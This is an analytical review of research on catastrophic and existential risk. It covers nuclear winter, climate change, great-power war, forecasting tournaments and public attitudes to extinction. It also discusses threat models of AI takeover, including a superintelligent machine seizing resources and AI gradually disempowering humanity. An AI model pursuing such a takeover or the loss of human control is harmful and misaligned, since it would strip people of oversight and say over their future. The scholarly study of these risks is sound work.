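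The trigger for the Covid-19 crisis was the virus passing to humans. The stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast international travel and the poor condition of many hospitals. Lawrence and colleagues judge that health systems have returned to roughly their previous state, but with more exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines. They think the pandemic has made another crisis more likely.

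They also argue that as long as stresses keep getting worse, a trigger will almost inevitably occur. If so, it is a mistake to dismiss a danger because each possible trigger is improbable. But the claim is hard to disprove. After any crisis, an analyst can find stresses that preceded it, and if no crisis happens, the analyst can say that the trigger has not come yet. The report lists indicators for tracking each stress, so researchers could test the claim fairly by recording those indicators in advance and then checking whether similar shocks do more damage where the stresses are higher.

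### A simulated famine

The simulation of nuclear war by Lili Xia and colleagues, which produced the estimate of more than five billion deaths, traces the effects of a disaster from one system to the next. A climate model calculates how soot from burning cities would cool the Earth. Crop and fishery models then calculate how much food each country could still produce. The researchers ran six scenarios, with 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot. They assumed that international food trade would stop, and counted as dead everyone the remaining food could not feed by the end of the second year.

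Crops would provide about 7% fewer calories over the first few years with the least soot, and the loss would reach about 90% with the most. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, including many in countries that took no part. This war, which Bostrom gives as an example of one that is not existential, could therefore cause famine on several continents, even though about six billion people would survive.

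The simulation takes the amount of soot as an input, so its results are not forecasts of what any particular war would do. Clare thinks that even a large nuclear exchange would probably not cause a severe nuclear winter. The simulation also assumes that trade ends, and fewer people might starve if some countries kept exporting. It leaves out wars over food and the breakdown of governments, which could make things worse. It ends with billions of people alive and does not address whether they would rebuild.

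### AI as a source of many small disruptions

Several researchers have studied how smaller harms from AI might add up to an existential catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI can raise existential risk by making other dangers worse. They argue that this can happen with systems much weaker than those in the better-known scenario, in which a machine far more capable than people takes control.

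These studies trace most of the effects to AI's influence on power and information. Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear-armed states and take attention away from other dangers. Algorithms that select posts to keep users engaged can spread false claims about vaccines, which would make a severe pandemic harder to control. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

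The early steps in these pathways have the best support. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and point to the misinformation that circulated during Covid-19. They do not measure how much any of this changes the chance of an existential catastrophe. They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits, though they mention that it can help detect cyberattacks. Their paper therefore supports the claim that AI can cause harm through these pathways, but not that it raises existential risk overall, as Ord's measure of a risk factor requires.

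Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the resources it needs to pursue its goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The danger then comes from how the disruptions interact, so no single AI system has to be very powerful.

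A simple calculation shows how smaller disruptions could combine. Suppose society collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience, R, and the chance that a shock is that large is e^(−R). If R is 10, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 22,000 per shock. Suppose ten disruptions each lower R by 0.5. Each one multiplies the chance of collapse by about 1.65, so after all ten it is about 1 in 150. The tenth disruption adds about 90 times as much risk as the first, although both lower R by the same amount.

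If society repairs the damage from each disruption before the next, the chance never rises above about 1 in 13,000. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how fast people repair the damage. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

### One scenario, link by link

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything. Hackers use networks of these devices to attack critical infrastructure, private laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.

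The main sequence has six links, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Link | What already has evidence | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI fakes and tailored propaganda damage public trust | Convincing fakes and organised disinformation campaigns exist | Rational public debate becomes nearly impossible |
| Surveillance makes people afraid to speak | Governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against opponents or activists, and researchers have found self-censorship under surveillance | This happens almost everywhere |
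| AI destabilises the economy | Automated trading can turn one error into a chain of reactions | Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone |
| A cyberattack blacks out three continents | The failure of one power station can spread through a grid | Several grids fail at once and stay down |
| Markets crash, riots spread and governments stop cooperating | Distrust and national rivalry weakened the response to Covid-19 | Almost no effective international response remains |
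| Regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation never recovers | Regional conflicts have grown into world wars | The collapse is permanent |

The evidence is strongest for the separate harms at the start of the chain, and there is no evidence that the collapse would be permanent. The fourth link is especially important. If engineers restored most of the power within a week, the riots and market crashes might be severe but temporary. But if the grids stayed down for a year, hospitals, water pumps and food distribution would fail in many places, making the later links much more likely.

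Kasirzadeh presents the story as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability. Any estimate would depend heavily on the probability assigned to each of the six links. If each link had a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 1.6%. If each had a 10% chance, the probability would be one in a million. Other sequences could lead to the same result, so the probability of this one is not the total accumulative risk. But comparing that total risk with other risks requires some way to narrow these ranges.

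### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future without a war, a blackout or any other obvious disaster. They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason, that economies and governments need people, matters more.

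In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people want.

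Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that used AI, and a government might fear falling behind a rival. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money lobbying for rules that favoured its use, and then profit more.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, this could move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. They compare this with governments funded by oil revenue, which often have less need to listen to citizens.

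At first people might be richer than ever while having less and less say in what happened. Later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food, because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall below today's. Their view goes further than most systemic accounts, which end with a crisis or a collapse. It also makes the severity threshold hard to apply, because no particular job, law or election would mark when the catastrophe happened.

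The comparison with oil states supports one step of the argument, but it has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence. Defenders of the argument would probably reply that these countries still need other citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so nobody has yet seen what happens when a state needs hardly anyone. That is fair, but it also means that existing cases cannot confirm the prediction. The weakest step is the claim that people's loss of power would be permanent, since they would have many years to notice the change and could try to reverse it while they still had power.

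### What the field studies

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the most influential approach to existential risk ignores what other fields have learned about assessing risk and sorts dangers into arbitrary categories. An analyst who studies one hazard at a time can miss a catastrophe caused by several together. In Kasirzadeh's story, specialists in cyberattacks, disinformation and economics could each correctly conclude that their own problem would not end civilisation by itself.

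*The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a survey of the field by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), gives this criticism some support. They searched a database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They then grouped documents that cite the same sources and removed irrelevant ones, which left ten clusters. The number of documents per year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

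AI has the most documents, with climate change a close second. Pandemics and new biotechnology also have their own clusters, but nuclear war does not, even though researchers have studied it for about as long as climate change. None of the ten clusters is mainly about how different dangers interact. The closest may be the one on climate change, where Jehn and colleagues see an emerging consensus that a catastrophe would probably come from several interacting stresses. One study in that cluster mapped the feedbacks between climate and society and identified food insecurity as the most worrying pathway.

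These results are limited evidence for Cremer and Kemp's claim. The search found only documents that use one of the two phrases, but much of the research on systemic risk uses other terms. A paper about AI may also discuss AI's effects on war or pandemics, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's does. Kemp also co-wrote this survey and the framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues, so the three works are not independent. Some researchers who list hazards separately still consider interactions. Ord, for example, estimates separate risks but also considers risk factors.

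### Objections to systemic accounts

The main objection is that these accounts are too flexible to test. If anything can affect anything else, a researcher can draw a path from almost any social problem to the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies to a version of this objection that complexity is an advantage, because a model that includes interactions is more realistic than a story about a single machine. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and running simulations to refine the hypothesis.

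The proposal is better than the reply. A model with more connections can be less accurate than a simple one if nobody has measured the connections. Monitoring would help if researchers said in advance what they expected to see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest suitable measures, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. If AI's share of output rose for years while citizens kept their influence over governments, that would count against their argument.

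Systemic accounts also rarely give probabilities. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain that nobody knows all the possible outcomes of such a complex system, let alone how likely each one is. They recommend structured methods for collecting expert judgements. The lack of an estimate is no reason to treat a risk as either zero or large. A donor choosing between preventing blackouts and preventing engineered pandemics gets little help from a diagram that connects both to collapse.

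Another problem is that many of the accounts stop at collapse, and past societies have recovered from collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than earlier civilisations, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region to the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, because trade and travel recovered.

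Arnscheidt and colleagues have a better reply, based on latent risk. Without easily reached fossil fuels, survivors might be unable to industrialise again. Without industrial farming, the population would fall and might split into isolated groups. These groups could die out because they are too small to cooperate effectively, even if they are still much larger than they need to be to avoid inbreeding. A collapse could therefore lead to extinction even if the Earth remains habitable. But Arnscheidt and colleagues describe all reasoning about life after a collapse as speculative and call extinction "a high bar". Rodriguez, who looked at similar problems in a study of collapse, thinks survivors would probably get through the first generation unless very few were left.

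These objections are serious for someone who wants to rank AI surveillance against asteroids by how much existential risk each one adds, but they matter less for choosing precautions that would block many pathways to catastrophe at once. Power grids that engineers can separate and restart by hand would limit the damage from a cyberattack, a solar storm or a war. A government could justify paying for such grids because they would shorten ordinary blackouts, even if it didn't know which disaster would come first or whether that disaster could lead to extinction.

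## Estimates by experts and forecasters

A donor who has to choose between risks needs numerical estimates, and several people and groups have published some. Almost all of them are judgements, and they differ in what they count, what period they cover, and whether they include indirect effects.

Other researchers often compare their estimates with those Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. His estimates by immediate cause include 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. On these figures, nuclear war and climate change together account for just over 1% of existential risk.

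In February 2024 Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them. He gave no new numbers, because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed very much. A figure of 1 in 1,000 rounded in this way could mean anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, so a risk could double without changing the rounded figure.

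He had two reasons for lowering the climate risk. The world is emitting much less carbon than in the worst scenario that climate scientists had modelled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its estimate of how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Only the lower emissions made the world safer, since the narrower range showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along. His 2020 figure for nuclear war was low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. By 2024 he expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

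### Great-power war

Ord's list has no separate entry for war between great powers, though he thinks it accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 percentage points. In 2022 Clare estimated a similar 1–2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100.

Clare put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. One step in his model is nuclear winter. Rodriguez had estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter, but Clare lowered this to about 5% because the research behind it is controversial.

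Dividing Clare's total of 1–2% by the 35% chance of war gives a 3–6% chance that a great-power war would lead to an existential disaster. Clare notes that his total is consistent with Ord's figure, but this is weak confirmation because almost all of Clare's total comes from guesses about weapons nobody has invented yet.

The 80,000 Hours guide to great-power conflict shows that estimates of extinction risk from war depend heavily on the method. One approach extrapolates from the number of soldiers killed in wars since 1816, most of which were small and a few enormous. A statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller suggests that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% risk of extinction.

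The guide's other approach adds up the risks from different sources. It puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at 0.01% over a century and attributes perhaps half of that, or 0.005%, to major wars. It then assumes that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting each add about another 0.005%. The total is 0.025%, a sixtieth of the figure from the statistical model.

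Both approaches have serious weaknesses. Braumoeller's model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than any in the data, and some of those data come from wars fought with cannons and horses. There is no evidence for the other approach's assumption that the five contributions are equal. The guide puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025–1%, and doubles this to 0.05–2% to allow for smaller wars that do lasting damage. This range leaves out the ways conflict makes other risks worse, such as by preventing governments from cooperating on AI. It therefore omits much of what Ord's figure of one-tenth is meant to capture.

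### The dispute over climate change

John Halstead's estimates for climate change are far lower. His *Climate change and longtermism* (2022) summarises a report of about 400 pages that he wrote as part of the research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

Halstead expects about 2.7°C of warming on current policies, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. He thinks the most plausible way for warming to kill everyone is runaway feedbacks. Models suggest that these would require a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, about seven times the level when he wrote, and he thinks there is too little recoverable fossil fuel to reach that concentration. He built several models of the direct extinction risk and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

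He considers war between great powers the main indirect danger. In the most plausible sequence, warming damages agriculture, which leads to civil conflict and then to conflict between countries. He finds it difficult to see this causing a war between the United States and either Russia or China, and thinks it could matter more for India's relations with Pakistan and China. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He warns that there is essentially no literature on many of the inputs and that the numbers could give a false impression of precision.

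Critics who replied online objected more to what he had left out than to his facts about the climate. One asked for evidence that great-power conflict was the main indirect effect. They also questioned the model's assumption that most existential risk comes from AI, biotechnology and unforeseen technologies, because the model would then miss a collapse that climate change helped to cause in some other way.

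Halstead replied that he largely took this assumption as given because his view of the main risks was similar to Ord's. He said conflict was the most obvious indirect risk, and that the report also covered food, drought, crime and tipping points. He argued that his division into direct and indirect effects was exhaustive, and asked for a concrete pathway he had missed. The critic described one in which harvests fail in several food-producing regions at once, an engineered pandemic coincides with a drought, a war over water draws in major powers and the Indian government collapses.

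Halstead's two categories cover every possible effect, but he may not have found every indirect pathway. The other pathways are not necessarily small just because conflict is the most obvious one. The critic's scenario is no better supported. It requires many events to coincide, the critic gave no probability for any of them, and it ends before extinction or permanent collapse.

Halstead and Ord disagree about how much climate change adds to existential risk. If the total risk is one in six, adding Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 would increase it by less than one part in ten thousand, and even adding 1 in 1,000 would increase it by only 0.6%. In Ord's rough sketch, ordinary warming adds a third of a percentage point through engineered pandemics alone, more than 300 times Halstead's best guess. An effect as small as one part in ten thousand is hard to defend for something that will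 put pressure on many governments for decades, but Ord's figure is also a guess. A comment on *Climate change problem profile* quotes a guess by 80,000 Hours that falls between the two, with an indirect contribution of at most about 1 in 1,000.

Halstead also argues that greater direct risks usually have greater indirect effects, so counting indirect effects would not move climate change up the ranking. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but Ord's figures include an exception. He attributes only 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to nuclear war as an immediate cause, but about 1.7 points to great-power war as a risk factor.

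Halstead bases his practical advice partly on current spending. He estimates that society spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change, including $10 billion from philanthropists, and far less on other global catastrophic risks. He wants those risks to receive comparable attention, and would also like governments to spend more on climate change.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

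Few studies have asked the same people about both lesser catastrophes and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute rewarded them for predicting what the others would say.

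The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction.

In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' median forecasts by cause. The last column below shows the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

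| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Someone using these forecasts to choose a priority would therefore start with nuclear war or AI depending on the severity threshold they set.

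The ratio for all causes is about one in nine, but this is not the chance that a lesser catastrophe leads to extinction, because an event that kills everyone within a month counts towards both forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance to catastrophes that most people survive and a 1% chance to events that kill everyone at once. Her ratio is 1% divided by 9%, or 11%, even if she is certain that no survivable catastrophe would lead to extinction.

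Dividing one median by another can also give a figure that none of the forecasters believes. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 5%. The medians are 10% and 1%, so the ratio of medians is 10%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 1% and 25%, with a median of 25%.

The ratio may also leave out the indirect effects that matter most for lesser risks. If a catastrophe in 2095 led to extinction in 2130, the extinction would fall outside the forecasts, which end in 2100. If a nuclear war in 2050 left governments too hostile to control AI, and AI killed everyone in 2080, forecasters would probably attribute the extinction to AI. A permanent dictatorship would not count as extinction. To measure a disaster's indirect effect, forecasters would have to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe with and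 without the disaster.

Rodriguez's work on collapse comes closer to this because she starts with the survivors and asks whether they would die out. Even in the case Clare cites, with only 800,000 survivors, the chance of extinction is at most about 1 in 5,000 unless each separate group is very likely to die out.

Rodriguez's estimate is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%. If each such catastrophe had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to extinction, the extinction risk would be 0.0008%, but their forecast was about 90 times higher. They may have expected some wars to leave far fewer survivors, or thought that the surviving groups were likely to fail together. Her estimate also excludes a second catastrophe, so it does not show that a collapse would add little to existential risk.

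### Forecasts from 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

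The institute also calculated what share of catastrophic risk each expert attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares, which avoids the problem of dividing medians. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. These results do not include a forecast of extinction, so they cannot update the comparison from 2022.

The panel also forecast the loss of democracy, a lesser risk that extinction forecasts don't cover. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This could affect the long-term future by weakening international cooperation or determining which values become permanent, even if it never killed a tenth of humanity.

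*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, with examples such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of such harm within five years if current trends continue. A million deaths is about 1/800 of the toll in the institute's definition, and Covid-19 exceeded both a million deaths and $100 billion in losses many times over.

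Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, also has forecasts of outcomes closer to extinction. A 2026 update of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

### Comparing the estimates

| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
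|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Ord, 2020 | The part of that risk due to great-power war | About 1.7 percentage points |
| Clare, 2022 | Existential disaster due to great-power war by 2100 | 1–2% |
| 80,000 Hours, using forecasts from 2023 | Serious long-term damage from war itself this century | 0.05–2% |
| Halstead, 2022 | Extinction from the direct effects of climate change, over all time | No more than about 1 in 100,000 |
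| Halstead, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from the indirect effects of climate change | About 1 in 100,000, and at most about 1 in 1,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100; extinction by 2100 | 9%; 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2022 | The same | 20%; 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid | 15% |
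| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% |

Nobody can test most of these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This result gives no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2100, and people who forecast well over three years may not do so over eighty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still describes checking such judgements against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge.

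The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from general outlook rather than evidence about each danger. The choice of participants matters too, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement.

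The wording of a question can change the answer even more. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, according to readers who discussed the results. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but it could still be large.

Estimates are hard to compare because their definitions are inconsistent. Ord's one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe over a hundred years, but *The Economics of p(doom)* reports it as the probability of extinction by 2100. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticizes Metaculus for giving a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 while other questions on the site implied a 3.7% or 12.2% chance of a population decline of more than 95%. These figures can all be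 correct, because a 95% decline would leave 400 million people alive, but they show how much an estimate can rise when it includes near-extinction.

Some estimates leave out indirect pathways. Clare's excludes tension that never leads to war, and the 80,000 Hours range excludes war's effects on other risks. A list of causes may also miss combinations of them. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts for the five causes in the table add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% forecast for all causes. The rest could come from combinations or from dangers not on the list, although medians need not add up to the total even if the list is complete.

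Adding estimates together can count the same risk twice. Ord's one-in-six total already includes the 1.7 percentage points he attributes to great-power war, mostly under headings such as AI and engineered pandemics. Forecasts for AI and for pathogens could likewise both include an AI-assisted pandemic. In the Delphi study, all 24 kinds of AI risk had more than an estimated 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with practical safeguards. Those chances add up to more than 120%, so the catastrophes cannot all be mutually exclusive.

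## Experiments on how people judge and combine risks

Even with perfectly accurate forecasts, people would still have to decide how bad each outcome is and how to divide money among the risks. Researchers have run experiments on both judgements, mostly with members of the public. Other researchers have tested whether hearing about the largest dangers makes people care less about smaller ones.

### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

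Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The study classified those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

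Each participant saw one of five versions of the question, assigned at random. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | – |
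| The catastrophe makes people sterile but does not kill them | 47% | 29% | – |
| Basic version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors recover and humanity has a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's prediction was correct. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. The zebra and sterility versions both make the victims' suffering less prominent, and in Britain each roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The sterility result was weaker in the United States, where the difference from the basic version was not statistically significant.

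Doubts about recovery could explain part of the pattern. The basic version leaves open whether humanity would recover from losing 80% of its population, whereas the reminder says it could and the last version says it does. Someone who expected the 80% catastrophe to ruin civilisation permanently could reasonably choose the first gap and still care a great deal about the future.

The Unjournal, a group that commissions evaluations of research, raised other doubts in an online comment based on a quick skim. It asked whether the description of a wonderful future leads participants towards the answer, and whether quick, hypothetical choices by an online panel reveal much about the public's views. The first worry is reasonable, since the version with that description also tells participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. But as The Unjournal acknowledges, the result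 shows that people are not extremely resistant to Parfit's view.

The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order. Among the students, that was a third of those who saw the basic version but only 15% of those who read about the wonderful future. If these people count as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the figures become 24% and 65% for the students and 19% and 67% for the British participants. The effect is therefore too large for the exclusions to explain.

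Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Many of them probably already knew Parfit's argument, so it is unclear whether they took up the cause because of this judgement or adopted the judgement afterwards.

These results bear on step 1 of the argument for setting lesser risks aside, that the probability of existential catastrophe matters overwhelmingly. Most people do not start from that view, but a majority can be mistaken, especially if they have not thought about the future at all. The majority in the last version also does not show that a severity threshold is justified. Those participants had to assume that the future would be wonderful, which is one of the points in dispute, and someone can think the second gap is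 bigger and still give great weight to the first.

### Whether people make extinction the top priority

The original team ran the replications in the United States and at Oxford. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with one author from that team, did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. It confirmed that most people consider extinction bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said so, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

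How highly people prioritise preventing extinction depends on what they compare it with. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. None of the other seven issues was a global catastrophe that humanity would survive, so the ranking does not show how the public would compare extinction with a severe pandemic or a world war.

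People rank extinction low even though they don't think it is extremely improbable. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century, and the median Chinese participant estimated 15%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median answers were 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. These thresholds are much higher than any that philosophers have proposed for ignoring a risk, although a risk can matter without being the top priority.

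Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the probability threshold people set for extinction in an experiment on 1,000 Americans. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to make the scale of extinction more obvious. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants. But they gave extinction about the same priority as the others did when choosing between it and issues such as healthcare.

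In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an outcome's probability by its size. Again, their priorities hardly differed from those of the untrained group, but the training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest as one explanation that people's priorities are relatively fixed. But the untrained group in this experiment leaned slightly towards current issues, while the comparison group in the city experiment leaned slightly towards extinction. The two groups differed by 1.2 points on a scale from −3 to +3, a much larger difference than either intervention produced. Priorities may therefore depend on the sample or the preceding questions, even if arguments about probability do not change them.

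### How people divide money among several risks

Elga and colleagues tested how well people combine risks. Participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent existential risks. For each risk, they saw the probability of disaster and how much that probability would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. They aimed to minimise the chance of any of the three disasters happening. In the first experiment, 783 Americans each solved six problems from a set of 120.

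All else equal, money should go first to the risk that humanity is least likely to survive. Suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 10%, 40% and 60%, and the whole budget would raise any one of them by 20 percentage points. Without any spending, the chance of surviving all three is 2.4%. Dividing the money equally raises it to 5.2%, but spending everything on the first risk raises it to 7.2%. Someone who looked at each risk separately would miss this, because each dollar adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of surviving any one of them.

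On average, participants divided the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to risks that the money would reduce further, but gave too little extra to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted the same simple formula to the participants' answers and to the best divisions. The weight participants gave to the chance of survival was only about a quarter of what it should have been, and the weight they gave to the effect of the money was about four-fifths. Some of the evenness may come from averaging, because if half the people back one risk and half back another, the average is an even split.

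The second experiment tested whether presenting the problem differently would help. One group of 797 people saw chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which made the arithmetic much easier. Neither group did better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on total risk, but they did not test this.

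About 42% of the people recruited for the two experiments either did not finish or failed an attention check. Those who remained were presumably more careful, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the mistake. A more serious limitation is that the task had no diminishing returns. In real life, extra spending usually achieves less and less, which is a good reason to spread money around, and participants may have done so out of habit. They were also members of the public, so policymakers might have done better.

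Participants tended to spend too little on the most probable disasters and too much on the less probable ones, which is almost the reverse of neglecting lesser risks. But all three disasters would have ended humanity, so the experiments concern differences in probability, not severity.

The mistake also matters much less when the risks are small. On an online forum, a commenter called Vasco pointed out that one of the paper's examples has disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of survival. He thinks real risks are far lower, and that for risks of up to 10% people can add up the reductions. Elga mostly agreed. He calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, the improvement is worth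 about 24% more.

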